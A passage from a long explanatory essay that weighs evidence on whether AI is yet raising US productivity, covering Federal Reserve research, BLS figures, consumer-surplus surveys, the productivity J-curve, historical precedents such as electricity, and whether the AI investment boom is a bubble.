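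The formula also covers only savings on existing work, so it leaves out new products, and it treats AI's abilities as fixed even though the models keep improving. The most serious omission is probably research. If AI helps scientists make discoveries faster, productivity could keep growing faster for years, whereas a saving on customer support is a one-time gain. Carollo and colleagues think AI already appears to be speeding up research, and their examples include the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A mathematical proof adds almost nothing to GDP in the year someone finds it and may add nothing later, but some discoveries AI helps with will be worth a great deal.

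Other omissions make the estimates too high. The formula assumes that people and equipment freed from one task then produce something else of value, but a scientist whose extra ideas pile up in a backlog hasn't produced anything more. The formula also leaves out the hours that staff spend learning to use AI.

### What the Federal Reserve economists found

Economists can use formulas to estimate what AI might do to productivity. Carollo and colleagues, four economists at the Federal Reserve Board, looked at what it has done so far, reviewing the evidence on investment, adoption, prices, jobs and productivity. Their paper came out in November 2026, the same month as the AI100 report, and reached much the same conclusion about productivity. AI's effect appears small so far, and the recent pickup in productivity growth "likely reflects factors that predated" the spread of generative AI.

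Carollo and colleagues think AI is a general-purpose technology, the economists' term for an invention that spreads widely, leads to many other innovations and keeps improving. Electricity is the standard example. They think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity, but they don't find those effects in the data yet.

Light use is one likely reason. According to a summary of the paper on the Chinese financial site JRJ, surveys up to early 2026 found that more than 40 percent of workers used AI at work but only about 10 percent used it every day. Companies typically use it in a few areas such as IT, marketing and finance, and relatively little in research and development, where it might matter most for long-run growth.

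A rough calculation shows what this level of use could add up to. Say the 10 percent of workers who use AI daily save a tenth of their working time, and another 30 percent who use it occasionally save 2 percent of theirs:

$$0.10 \times 10\% + 0.30 \times 2\% = 1.6\%$$

If workers turned half of that time into extra output, national productivity would be about 0.8 percent higher than without AI. Spread over the three years or so since ChatGPT appeared, that is less than 0.3 percentage points a year. Even with fairly generous assumptions about daily users, the gain is small enough that it could go undetected in the national figures. The 0.8 percent total is also well above the 0.29 percent over three years that executives reported to Yotzov and colleagues.

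AI could also raise output per hour if companies produced as much with fewer people. Carollo and colleagues find some effect on the employment of people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations. One study they cite found that after large language models appeared, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16 percent relative to other workers. Companies mostly hired less rather than laying people off. But young people in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce, and Carollo and colleagues find the effect on total employment hard to detect.

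The paper's argument about timing matters most for the AI100 finding. US productivity growth picked up in the years after 2019, but ChatGPT didn't come out until November 2022, so AI can't have caused the initial improvement. The likely causes are changes that came with the pandemic, such as employers learning to manage with fewer staff when workers were scarce, and a burst of new businesses.

This is a good argument about how the pickup began but a weaker one about why it has continued. Suppose that changes from the pandemic added 0.8 percentage points a year to growth until 2023 and then faded to 0.3, while AI's contribution rose from nothing to 0.5. National productivity growth would not have changed after ChatGPT's release, even though AI would by then account for most of the extra growth. The national figures don't rule this out, but there is little direct evidence for it, and the surveys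 of executives count against it.

Carollo and colleagues completed most of their analysis in June 2026, and much of their data was older. Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of that year, so businesses were using far more AI when the paper came out than in the period it mostly describes. The Federal Reserve circulates the paper for comment as a staff working paper, and it does not represent the Board's views.

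Senior officials have nevertheless expressed a similar view. Schneider (2026), in *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*, reports a November speech by Philip Jefferson, the Federal Reserve's vice chair. Jefferson argued that the construction boom was raising prices now and that any productivity gains that could lower them would come later, but he didn't estimate when. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, is much more enthusiastic about AI but wasn't surprised by the staff paper. In *What the Federal Reserve Is Saying About the State of the AI* (2026), he accepts that AI has played little or no part in the recent productivity growth but expects that to change.

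The right level for interest rates depends partly on whether AI is raising productivity. Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026) describes Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh's case for keeping rates low, which is that AI will let the economy produce more. If the central bank acts on productivity gains that turn out not to exist, inflation will rise, but ignoring real gains would hold back growth unnecessarily. Alberto Musalem, the president of the St. Louis Fed, thought it would be risky to count on future productivity to solve today's inflation.

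### The case that AI is already visible

Erik Brynjolfsson, the Stanford economist who co-wrote the customer-support study, thinks the gains have arrived. He made the case in a February 2026 *Financial Times* article, "The AI productivity take-off is finally visible". Carrigan (2026), in *The AI-productivity pay off is here and it’s slightly terrifying*, quotes its main argument. The government had just cut its count of jobs added in 2025 by about 403,000, yet the economy was still growing strongly, at a rate of 3.7 percent in the fourth quarter. If fewer workers than previously thought had produced the same output, each must have produced more. Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity grew by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade.

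The logic is sound, but the effect is small. The United States has about 160 million jobs on company and government payrolls, so removing 403,000 of them raises output per worker by about 0.25 percent. That doesn't explain a jump from 1.4 to 2.7 percent. Fourth-quarter growth also turned out to be well below 3.7 percent. Official productivity figures released in March showed growth of 2.2 percent for 2025, half a point below Brynjolfsson's estimate.

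Brynjolfsson's 2.7 percent for 2025 would only have matched the previous year's growth. Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) reports that productivity also grew by 2.7 percent in 2024, when businesses were using much less AI. The first published figures showed productivity growth slowing in 2025. Anyone who attributes the 2025 growth to AI needs to explain why it wasn't higher than in 2024.

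Other economists replied similarly. Fortune (2026) contrasted Brynjolfsson's article with Slok's remark that AI is "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data", which echoes a famous 1980s line about computers. Wilkins reports in *You’ll Snort-Laugh When You Learn How Much AI Actually Added* that Dario Perkins of the research firm TS Lombard agreed that US productivity had been strong and hiring weak, but attributed both to the business cycle. Companies that are unsure about the future often delay hiring and ask more of their existing staff, which raises output per hour for a while without any new technology. The Decoder raised the possibility that the economic growth in Brynjolfsson's argument came from building AI infrastructure rather than from using AI.

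Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told the Chinese business news outlet Yicai in July 2026 that the growth in labour productivity in 2024 and 2025 didn't come from total factor productivity. By his calculation, total factor productivity was falling in the first part of 2026. If that's right, companies had bought a lot of equipment and were not yet getting more out of it, as one would expect in the middle of a construction boom. His account fits the AI100 panel's finding better than any of the other replies.

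Jason Furman's position falls between Mihov's and Brynjolfsson's. He told Yicai at about the same time that AI had probably added a total of about 0.5 percentage points to US productivity since 2019. By Furman's count, productivity had grown by 2.1 percent a year since the end of 2019, or about 14.5 percent altogether. At the 2010s rate of 1.5 percent a year, it would have grown by about 10 percent. AI would then account for a little over a tenth of the difference.

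Furman expects productivity growth to rise in future from 1.5 percent a year to about 2.5 percent, but not to the 10 percent that some people in Silicon Valley predict. By November, Furman (2026) wrote in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that "if you squint, you can see signs" of AI in productivity, and that these signs were debatable and not large.

Furman's 0.5 points may be the best single guess, although it is an expert's judgement and not the output of a model. It is close to what the adoption figures would suggest. The AI100 panel and Brynjolfsson could both be partly right, because a gain of half a percent would be worth about $150 billion a year and still be hard to find in the national data.

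The San Francisco Fed's *The AI Moment?* noted in February 2026 that most studies of national productivity find limited evidence of a significant effect from AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*, reports that Goldman Sachs found no meaningful relationship across the economy but did find gains of about 30 percent in two uses. Both findings can be true if those two uses are a small part of the economy.

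### Why a few good quarters don't settle it

The latest official figures, released on 8 December 2026, seem to support Brynjolfsson. Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, according to *Productivity and Costs* (2026), a quarterly release from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). Output rose without an increase in hours worked. The figures exclude farms and the government.

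| Period | Growth in US output per hour, percent a year |
|---|---|
| Early 1947 to late 2026 | 2.2 |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5 |
| Late 2019 to late 2026 | 2.3 |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4 |
| Third quarter of 2026 alone, as an annual rate | 4.9 |

Productivity grew 2.4 percent over the whole year, barely above the average since 2019, while AI companies' sales to businesses grew enormously. If AI had begun to make a large difference to the country's productivity, growth should have started to accelerate that year, but so far it hasn't accelerated much. The average since 2019 is also close to the long-run average since 1947, so the slow 2010s may be the period that needs explaining, rather than the years since.

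The 4.9 percent figure is uncertain. BLS had put the same quarter at 3.6 percent a month earlier, and raised the figure mainly because new data showed more output than it had first estimated. An annual rate of 4.9 percent means growth of 1.2 percent within the quarter, and 3.6 percent means 0.9 percent. The revision therefore amounted to about 0.3 percent of output, as large as the entire effect of AI over three years that executives reported to Yotzov and colleagues. The rates also vary widely between quarters, so one high rate is weak evidence that AI is raising productivity. BLS first put the second quarter of 2026 at 1.4 percent, according to Newsroom America.

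The same release reports a more striking gain for corporations outside finance, whose output per hour rose by 5.0 percent over the year. Their profit per unit of output rose by 18.7 percent. Gains of that size would be very hard to dismiss if they lasted, but this group includes Nvidia, Microsoft and the other big sellers of AI. Its output figures draw on company income, so booming profits at a few companies can raise the total. Productivity in manufacturing, which has little to sell to the AI industry apart from equipment, fell by 0.1 percent over the same year.

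It's possible to work out roughly how long one would have to wait for an answer. Suppose productivity growth in a typical year lands about 1 percentage point above or below its long-run average for reasons unrelated to AI. Averaging over several years reduces this noise, but only by the square root of the number of years, so four years of data halve it. A cautious economist would want AI's effect to be at least twice as large as the noise that remains:

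$$\text{years needed} \approx \left(\frac{2 \times 1}{\text{AI's yearly contribution, in percentage points}}\right)^2$$

| AI's contribution to yearly growth | Years of data needed |
|---|---|
| 0.07 points, the pace of Acemoglu's first estimate | about 800 |
| 0.25 points | 64 |
| 0.5 points | 16 |
| 1 point, the improvement Furman expects | 4 |
| 2 points | 1 |

The productivity gain Acemoglu predicts is too small ever to show up in the national figures, while the gain predicted by the more optimistic people in Silicon Valley would be obvious without statistical analysis. The AI100 panel's observation that AI isn't visible in macroeconomic data is therefore good evidence against a gain of 2 percentage points a year, some evidence against 1 point, and hardly any against a quarter of a point.

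A long run of strong growth still wouldn't show what caused it. Brynjolfsson has a $400 bet with Robert Gordon, a Northwestern University economist who doubts that digital technology will do much for growth. Brynjolfsson wins if US productivity grows by more than 1.8 percent a year on average in the 2020s. After nearly seven years of 2.3 percent growth, it has to grow by only about 0.8 percent a year for the rest of the decade. He will probably win, but much of the growth will have come in years when hardly anyone was using generative AI at work.

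Comparing industries is a better way to find the cause. If AI raises productivity, industries that use it heavily should improve more than those that don't, whatever is happening to the economy as a whole. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US national accounts, attempts this comparison in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*. In its main model, AI raises productivity and lets industries produce with fewer inputs. But the result is less robust under a different assumption about when AI became widespread, a date nobody knows with much confidence. The model also links AI to a shift towards younger workers, whereas the employment study that Carollo and colleagues cite found that young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI were losing out.

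## Could the gains be real but hidden or late?

People who think AI is worth its cost respond to weak national figures by arguing that the statistics miss much of the gain or that the gain takes years to arrive. If the statistics miss it, the AI100 panel looked in the wrong place. If the gain is only late, the panel was right about 2026, because it said that AI is not paying its way yet, which leaves room for later gains.

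### More than twenty times as much AI every year

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, and Patrick McKelvey of the Bank of Canada make the boldest case that official figures miss something. The Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank, published their policy brief in May 2026, and the calculations are in their working paper, *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026). National accounts scatter AI across cloud computing, software and professional services, so they estimate total US output of AI from the ground up:

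1. They start with the electricity that AI data centres use and work out how many hours of chip time it can power.
2. They price each hour at the cheapest contract rate for renting that type of chip. This puts spending on AI computing at $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025, a rise of more than 140 percent each year.
3. They assume that half of the computing goes on inference and half on developing models.
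4. They adjust both halves for quality, because a dollar bought much better AI in 2025 than in 2024.

Statisticians already make this kind of adjustment for computers. If this year's $1,000 laptop is twice as good as last year's, they count it as two laptops. The adjustment for AI is very large. Korinek and McKelvey tracked the cheapest model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, at each level of test performance, and found that the price per token fell by about 97 percent a year. Newer models also write longer answers, so the price of an answer of a given quality fell by less, about 94 percent. So a dollar bought 16 times as much as a year earlier. For model development, they used an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by about two-thirds a year.

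The growth rates for 2025 follow from these numbers:

| | Inference | Developing models |
|---|---|---|
| Increase before adjusting for quality | 2.4 times (spending) | 3.1 times (computing) |
| Adjustment for quality | 16 times | about 2.8 times |
| Quality-adjusted output | 39 times | 8.9 times |
| Growth | 3,754 percent | 788 percent |

The two growth rates average 2,271 percent, which means AI output was nearly 24 times that of the year before. A dollar bought only about 30 percent more computing in 2025 than in 2024, so most of the 16-fold improvement in inference must come from better models rather than better chips.

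Some of the inputs are weak. The even split between inference and development is based on anecdotes, and the method assumes that sellers' profit margins haven't changed much. But growth would still be more than 1,000 percent if both quality adjustments were halved.

Such a number is harder to interpret. At 2023 prices, the AI sector's contribution to US output in 2025 comes to $31 trillion, about as much as the entire US economy produces. At 2025 prices, it was $250 billion, roughly the revenue of the country's passenger airlines. People used that much AI only because its price had fallen so far since 2023.

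Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI developer Anthropic, which has an interest in people believing that AI is much bigger than its sales suggest. He did this research in his other roles, at the university and the Peterson Institute. The paper's conclusions are more modest than its headline number, and Korinek and McKelvey don't claim that mismeasurement of AI is yet large enough to change GDP figures materially. As an upper bound, they calculate that growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025 if every improvement in quality had passed straight into final goods and services.

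### What is cheaper AI worth?

Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI?* (2026) challenges that upper bound because, beyond some point, extra speed and power may be worth less and less to users. Someone who wants help writing a polite email gains little from a model that can also prove theorems. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that high scores on tests don't translate neatly into economic value.

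A fall in price puts limits on how much buyers have gained. By the paper's figures, Americans used about $45 billion of inference in 2024. The same amount, at the same quality, would have cost about $3 billion at 2025 prices. The saving of about $42 billion is the lower limit on buyers' gain.

The upper limit on the gain comes from valuing all the inference people used in 2025 at 2024 prices. They used $110 billion of inference, which would have cost about $1.75 trillion a year earlier, a saving of more than $1.6 trillion. The true gain must be smaller, because people declined to buy most of this AI at the old price. So the gain is between 0.1 and 5 percent of GDP, and price data can't narrow the range further.

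Businesses use much of this inference, and most executives surveyed around the start of 2026 had noticed no effect on productivity. Statisticians can miss an improvement in quality, such as a clearer contract or a more accurate diagnosis. But the most likely place for a large hidden gain is at home, where people use AI without paying for it.

### How the $172 billion was calculated

The AI Index takes its estimate of $172 billion a year in consumer surplus from *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026). In March 2026 the researchers asked about 1,900 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a sum of money. Each person got one offer, picked at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. Nearly everyone has a price, so the share of people who refuse falls as the offer rises. Plotting those shares gives a demand curve,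 and the area under it, up to $500, is the average value of the tools to a user. It came to $124.50 a month:

$$\$124.50 \times 115.3 \text{ million users} \times 12 \text{ months} \approx \$172 \text{ billion}$$

The typical user values the tools much less. Half of users would have given them up for about $11.50 a month. If everyone valued them at that amount, the total would be only $16 billion, so most of the surplus belongs to a minority who value AI very highly.

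The total also depends on the highest amount the researchers counted. Twelve percent of respondents refused even $500. If ten percent of users would also have refused $1,000, counting up to $1,000 would add at least $50 to the average and about $70 billion to the total.

A more serious weakness is that nobody received any money or lost access to anything, and it's easy to turn down an imaginary $200. Nearly half of the respondents used AI for work, and some of them were probably thinking of their jobs when they answered. That part of the value may already show up in their employers' output, so adding the $172 billion to GDP could count it twice. The estimate also leaves out harms, such as people losing skills they no longer practise. On the other hand, respondents may have forgotten about the AI built into search engines and other products.

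Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that any bias should be similar in each survey, which makes the trend more informative than the level. The median value rose from 52 cents a month in a small December 2024 survey to $3.39 in July 2025. The total for July 2025 was $116 billion, slightly more than the AI Index reports. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, which tracks the estimates, lists a total of $183 billion from the latest survey, in July 2026. But the average value per user fell slightly between March and July, and all of the growth came from new users.

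Some other evidence doesn't depend on hypothetical offers. UCLA Anderson Review's *Household Use of AI Yields Bigger Productivity Gains Than Seen by Business* describes a working paper based on the browsing histories of more than 200,000 American households before and after ChatGPT's launch. The paper found that people finished online chores faster and had more time for leisure. One of its authors adds, in *The largest productivity impact of AI may be happening at home*, that most ChatGPT messages are unrelated to work.

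Researchers could test the $172 billion estimate by paying people to stay off AI for a month and checking that they did. If nearly everyone accepted $20, the estimate would be far too high. A long decline in the value per user would also count against the estimate, because it would suggest that some of the early enthusiasm was novelty.

### Why users can gain while sellers lose money

The survey asked people to imagine losing every AI tool at once. No company can charge for preventing that loss, because each controls only its own product.

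Suppose a user would have to be paid $120 a month to give up chatbots altogether. Her favourite is worth that much to her, and a free rival is worth $112. She will switch if the favourite costs more than $8 a month, so its seller can charge her at most $8. If serving her costs $10 a month, the seller loses $2 a month at that price, while she gains $112.

The survey results are consistent with this. Users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude did not differ significantly in how highly they valued AI, and only about a quarter of respondents had access to a paid subscription. The researchers put worldwide consumer revenue from these tools at $14.2 billion in 2025, an eighth of their estimate of the surplus in the United States alone. They also cite the economist William Nordhaus, who found that innovators captured only about 3 percent of the gains from major technologies in the second half of the twentieth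 century.

Investors pay for some of what users enjoy, so it's fair to subtract the developers' losses from users' gains. OpenAI and Anthropic together had operating losses of about $29 billion in 2025. If American users' gains that year were even a third of the estimated $116 billion, they exceeded those losses. In that sense, AI could have been worth having in 2025, even though the gains did nothing to repay the developers' investors. To repay them, developers would have to turn some of the gains into revenue, for example through advertising or by charging more without driving customers to a rival.

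### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) makes the best-developed argument that the gains are late. Besides buying equipment, a company that adopts a general-purpose technology has to retrain its staff, rewrite its software and change who does what. This work is an investment, because it pays off later, but national accounts mostly don't count it as one, so they record the wages without any matching output.

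Say a company has 100 employees who each produce one unit a year. It adopts AI and assigns ten of them to reorganize the business for two years. After that, everyone goes back to production and is 10 percent more productive:

| Year | Employees producing | Employees reorganizing | Output that statisticians count | Counted output per employee | Output per employee, including the reorganization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
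| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 110 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

Statisticians see productivity fall by 10 percent in the first year, although nobody is working less effectively. In the third year they see it jump by 22 percent, which overstates the gain, because output including the reorganization rose by only 10 percent. Measured productivity dips and then climbs above where it started, so its chart looks roughly like a letter J. The company gives up 20 units of output and gets back 10 a year from the third year, so it breaks even at the end of the fourth year, not counting interest or the price of the AI.

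The first two years would have looked the same if the reorganization had failed, because one would expect a dip in productivity, or no gain yet, from both a J-curve and wasted spending.

The amount of hidden work would also have to keep growing, because a constant amount of reorganization lowers the level of productivity but doesn't slow its growth. To hide half a percentage point of growth for one year, American companies would have to move about 800,000 of the country's 160 million jobs into this kind of work, and to hide the same amount the next year, they would have to move another 800,000. After four years, 2 percent of the workforce would be reorganizing companies around AI, which would be hard to overlook. McKinsey's survey found that most organizations hadn't yet fundamentally redesigned how they work, so much of the dip may still lie ahead.

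Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated the hidden investment that went with earlier computers and software. Counting it makes total factor productivity 15.9 percent higher than the official level by the end of 2017. They couldn't observe this investment directly, so they inferred it from share prices. They reasoned that if investors value a company's computers at far more than the computers cost, the difference must be training, software and know-how. This works only if share prices are about right. In a bubble, inflated prices would look like hidden investment, so AI companies' high valuations can't show that a J-curve is under way.

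Not every investment produces a J-curve. In a 2018 draft, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson found almost no such effect from research and development, because companies have spent on it steadily for decades and the hidden costs and benefits roughly cancel out. They also found that hidden investment didn't explain why US productivity growth slowed after 2004, because there had been plenty of hidden investment before then too.

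American factories provide more direct evidence. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used Census Bureau data for 2017 and 2021 and found that factories lost productivity when they first adopted AI and gained later. Half-finished goods piled up and companies had to buy robots, so some of the losses were real and not just investment that statisticians had failed to count. Kristina McElheran told MIT Sloan that "AI isn't plug-and-play" and that established firms have particular trouble with it.

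The later gains went to early adopters that got through the initial losses, so the average gain overstates what a company could expect when it starts using AI. The data also end before ChatGPT, so they don't cover the kind of AI available in 2026. Only 22.8 percent of the factories used any AI in 2021, according to *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

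### Electric motors and computers

Electricity is the usual precedent for a long delay. Light bulbs were on sale by 1879, and New York and London had power stations by 1881, but History News Network notes that an observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient.

The economic historian Paul David explained why in a 1990 paper comparing the dynamo with the computer. A steam-powered factory had one big engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners stacked the floors around the engine and arranged the machines to suit the belts. When electricity arrived, many owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else, which saved little. Their old factories still worked, so it wasn't profitable to tear them down. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* dates the change to the 1920s, when factories began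 to give each machine its own motor and electric power finally affected productivity growth. Separate motors let owners lay out the machines in the order of the work. Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) found that electric motors saved energy, but that the larger benefit was getting more output from the same workers and equipment.

Computers took less time to raise productivity. In 1987, when businesses had been using them for about two decades, the economist Robert Solow wrote that one "can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", the line that Torsten Slok adapted for AI. US total factor productivity growth rose to about 1.6 percent a year in the mid-1990s and stayed there for about ten years. From 2005 to 2017 it was 0.4 percent a year.

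These precedents show that a technology can matter enormously without its effects appearing in the statistics for decades, but they don't show that AI is such a technology. People choose electricity and computers as examples because both eventually paid off, which leaves out inventions that still had no visible effect after forty years. Someone who relies on the electricity precedent could also keep expecting a gain until the 2060s without having to admit a mistake.

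### Is AI spreading too fast to be like electricity?

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to take decades to change the economy. They say that turning better models into useful products is slower than inventing them, and that people and organizations are slower still to change how they work. A hospital that wants AI to read its scans has to test it on its own patients, satisfy regulators, settle who is liable for mistakes and retrain its doctors. A better model does little to speed up most of these steps.

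The main counter-argument is that AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies did. Stanford HAI reports that generative AI reached about 53 percent of the population within three years of ChatGPT's release. Adoption of personal computers, counted from the IBM PC in 1981, and of the internet, counted from 1995, was much lower after three years.

But the comparison is a little unfair to the personal computer. In 1981 a family had to buy an expensive machine, while ChatGPT is free and works on a phone that people already own. The comparison also counts someone who occasionally tries a chatbot the same as someone who depends on one. Estimates of how many people use AI vary too, and the same chapter of the AI Index gives a Microsoft estimate of just 28.3 percent for the United States in late 2025. In nearly every business function, only a small percentage of organizations had fully scaled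 their use of AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own.

The adoption figures don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which is about how organizations work rather than how many people have used a chatbot. Its weak point is the assumption that people have to do all the reorganizing. Unlike a dynamo, AI can do some of that work itself by writing software, drafting procedures and training staff. If this speeds up the reorganizing, the delay could be much shorter than it was for electricity. AI won't help much where the obstacle is a regulator or a court.

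It is possible to expect rapid progress in AI without expecting rapid economic growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) are extremely optimistic about what AI will be able to do and think an explosion in its abilities has already begun. But they expect long delays before AI affects GDP, and think growth of 4 to 5 percent a year is reasonable to expect over the next 10 to 15 years. That would be extraordinary for a rich country, but far below the 10 to 15 percent that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested.

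A claim that the gains are coming later can be tested only if it includes a date. If the J-curve is right, companies that reorganized around AI in 2024 and 2025 should be pulling clearly ahead of similar companies by about 2028. If they have finished their training and redesign by then and still aren't pulling ahead, hidden investment can no longer explain the missing gains. Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong if AI produced a large jump in productivity within a year or two, in hospitals and banks as well as software companies.

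### Too late for the chips

A late gain may come after today's chips have stopped earning money, and even a shorter delay is expensive for their owners. Suppose a company spends $100 billion on chips that last six years and needs a return of 10 percent a year. If customers pay from the start, it must earn about $23 billion a year after running costs. If they pay nothing for the first three years, it must earn about $54 billion in each of the last three.

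Investors may be expecting the gains too soon. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) suggests that financial markets may have priced in the upswing of the J-curve before the economy has come through the dip.

However, customers can pay for AI before they see gains from it themselves. A company that spends three years reorganizing around AI will pay for it throughout, just as a factory owner paid for electricity before rearranging the machines. Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026 while most companies had little profit to show from AI. Today's chips can therefore pay for themselves even if productivity doesn't improve until the 2030s, but only if businesses keep buying more AI for years because they expect gains they haven't yet seen.

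## Is the AI investment boom a bubble?

The AI100 panel doesn't say whether the boom is a bubble. In its takeaway on economics, as Smith lists it, the panel reports only that AI investment is "fueling fears of a financial bubble". Its finding that AI is not yet paying its way doesn't settle the question, because that depends on what the investments earn later. Amazon, founded in 1994, didn't make an annual profit until 2003, but people who bought shares when it went public in 1997 and kept them did extremely well.

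### A market that depends on a few companies

The panel does show how heavily the American stock market depends on AI. By its figures, technology and communications companies produced about 60 percent of US stock-market gains in 2025, and Nvidia alone produced more than 15 percent. The Nvidia figure is easy to check. A company's contribution to a rise in a share index is roughly its weight in the index times the rise in its own shares. At the start of 2025 Nvidia made up about 6.6 percent of the S&P 500. Its shares rose by about 39 percent that year and the index by about 16.4 percent:

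$$\frac{6.6\% \times 39\%}{16.4\%} \approx 16\%$$

The 60 percent figure is a less precise measure of AI because the communications sector includes Disney and the phone companies, while index compilers put Amazon and Tesla in another sector. Fortune (2025) counts by company instead and finds that seven large technology companies produced roughly 75 percent of the S&P 500's gains between October 2022 and November 2025.

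Concentration means that many savers have more money tied to AI than they realize. WBHM's *AI and Nvidia have been bright spots in an uncertain economy* puts Nvidia at about 8 percent of the S&P 500, so someone with $100,000 in a fund that tracks the index would have about $8,000 in a single chip company. Concentration doesn't prove that share prices are too high, though. Profit margins at the same seven companies have risen sharply while other companies' margins have stayed flat, so one would expect their shares to do better.

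The panel also put Nvidia's value at over $5 trillion at the time of writing. Nvidia was worth just over $4 trillion on the day the report came out, according to AFP's *Nvidia falls more than 6 per cent, no longer second biggest company* (2026). Ten days later it was worth about $3.31 trillion, down from $5.84 trillion in early October, according to Cedar News' *Nvidia Loses About $2.5 Trillion in Market Value in 45 Days* (2026).

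Some of that fall had little to do with AI. News about the conduct of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, broke on the weekend of 7 and 8 November. Nvidia's shares fell more than 4 percent on the Monday, leaving the company worth $4.31 trillion, according to IANS's *Nvidia loses $1.57 trillion in market value amid AI growth fears* (2026). Nvidia must have been worth about $4.5 trillion before the weekend, so more than half of the fall from its peak came before the news. IANS cites investors' concerns about AI spending as well as the scrutiny of Huang.

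Nvidia's shares fell another 7.8 percent on 4 December as the company delayed its quarterly accounts, according to MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock falls further as 10-Q filing is delayed* (2026). The company admitted to weaknesses in its internal controls. Yet its quarterly revenue had risen by 103 percent in a year, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Shares Lose 26% Through Nov. 28 as Market Reassesses Valuation* (2026). Shareholders own a claim on many years of future profit, so they can lose a lot of money even when the current year is going very well.

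### Three things people mean by "bubble"

People who call AI a bubble may mean that share prices are too high, that companies are building more data centres than they can use, or that the technology isn't very useful. In past booms, some of these have often been true when others weren't.

Cisco, which makes equipment that directs internet traffic, was briefly the most valuable company in the world in March 2000. The internet became as important as Cisco's shareholders had hoped, and by 2025 the company's revenue was about three times what it had been in 2000. But its shares didn't return to their 2000 peak until December 2025, so people who bought at the top waited more than 25 years to get their money back, not counting dividends. The Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, fell by 78 percent between March 2000 and October 2002.

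Telecoms companies in the same boom laid far more fibre-optic cable than their customers needed, and much of it sat unused for years. WorldCom and Global Crossing, two of the largest builders, went bankrupt in 2002. The cable was still available when people began to watch video online.

Railways followed a similar course. British railway shares lost more than half their value between 1845 and 1850, after companies had raised money for more lines than the traffic could support. In the United States, companies that owned about a quarter of the country's track went bankrupt in the 1890s. Most of the trains kept running, because bankruptcy changes who owns a railway and how much the owner has paid for it. Suppose investors spend $100 million on a line, expecting it to earn $10 million a year after running costs, but it earns only $4 million. The company can't pay its lenders, and a new owner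 buys the line for $40 million, leaving the original investors with a loss of $60 million. The same $4 million a year is now a 10 percent return, so the new owner can keep the trains running at a profit.

AI investment has already been through something similar with self-driving cars, where investors who were right about the technology could still lose everything by backing the wrong company. Huxiu's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), an analysis of 914 AI companies over seventy years, finds that self-driving companies raised $11.1 billion in 2021, $1.7 billion in 2023 and $18.7 billion in the first eleven months of 2026. Cruise, an early leader, lost more than $10 billion in total. When investment recovered, 68 percent of it went to its rival Waymo.

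Sometimes the product becomes obsolete. In the 1980s several companies sold Lisp machines, expensive computers designed to run AI programs, until cheaper general-purpose computers replaced them. Huxiu reports that the assets of Symbolics, the best-known maker, fetched about $535,000 in 1995. The industry was small, so its collapse mostly hurt AI researchers and their backers.

Because so much money is now committed to AI, the three claims are partly linked. If AI turned out to be of little use, its sellers' shares would also be overpriced and many data centres would be surplus. But overpriced shares or surplus data centres wouldn't prove that AI is of little use, and its success could even create a surplus. Suppose demand for AI doubles in a year while better software cuts the computing needed for each answer by two-thirds. The industry would then need only two-thirds as many chips as before,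 and demand would have to triple to keep the existing chips busy.

Storm (2025), in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*, combines the three claims, arguing that the strategy of improving AI by adding data and computing power "must fail" and that the data-centre bubble will pop. The AI100 panel agrees that scaling is running into limits, but describes a shift towards models that use more computing time for reasoning. AI kept improving quickly in the year after Storm's paper, and it now solves mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. This progress makes the claim that AI is useless the least convincing of the three, but it does little to show that companies are building the right number of data centres or that investors are paying the right price for shares.

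### What the two sides say to each other

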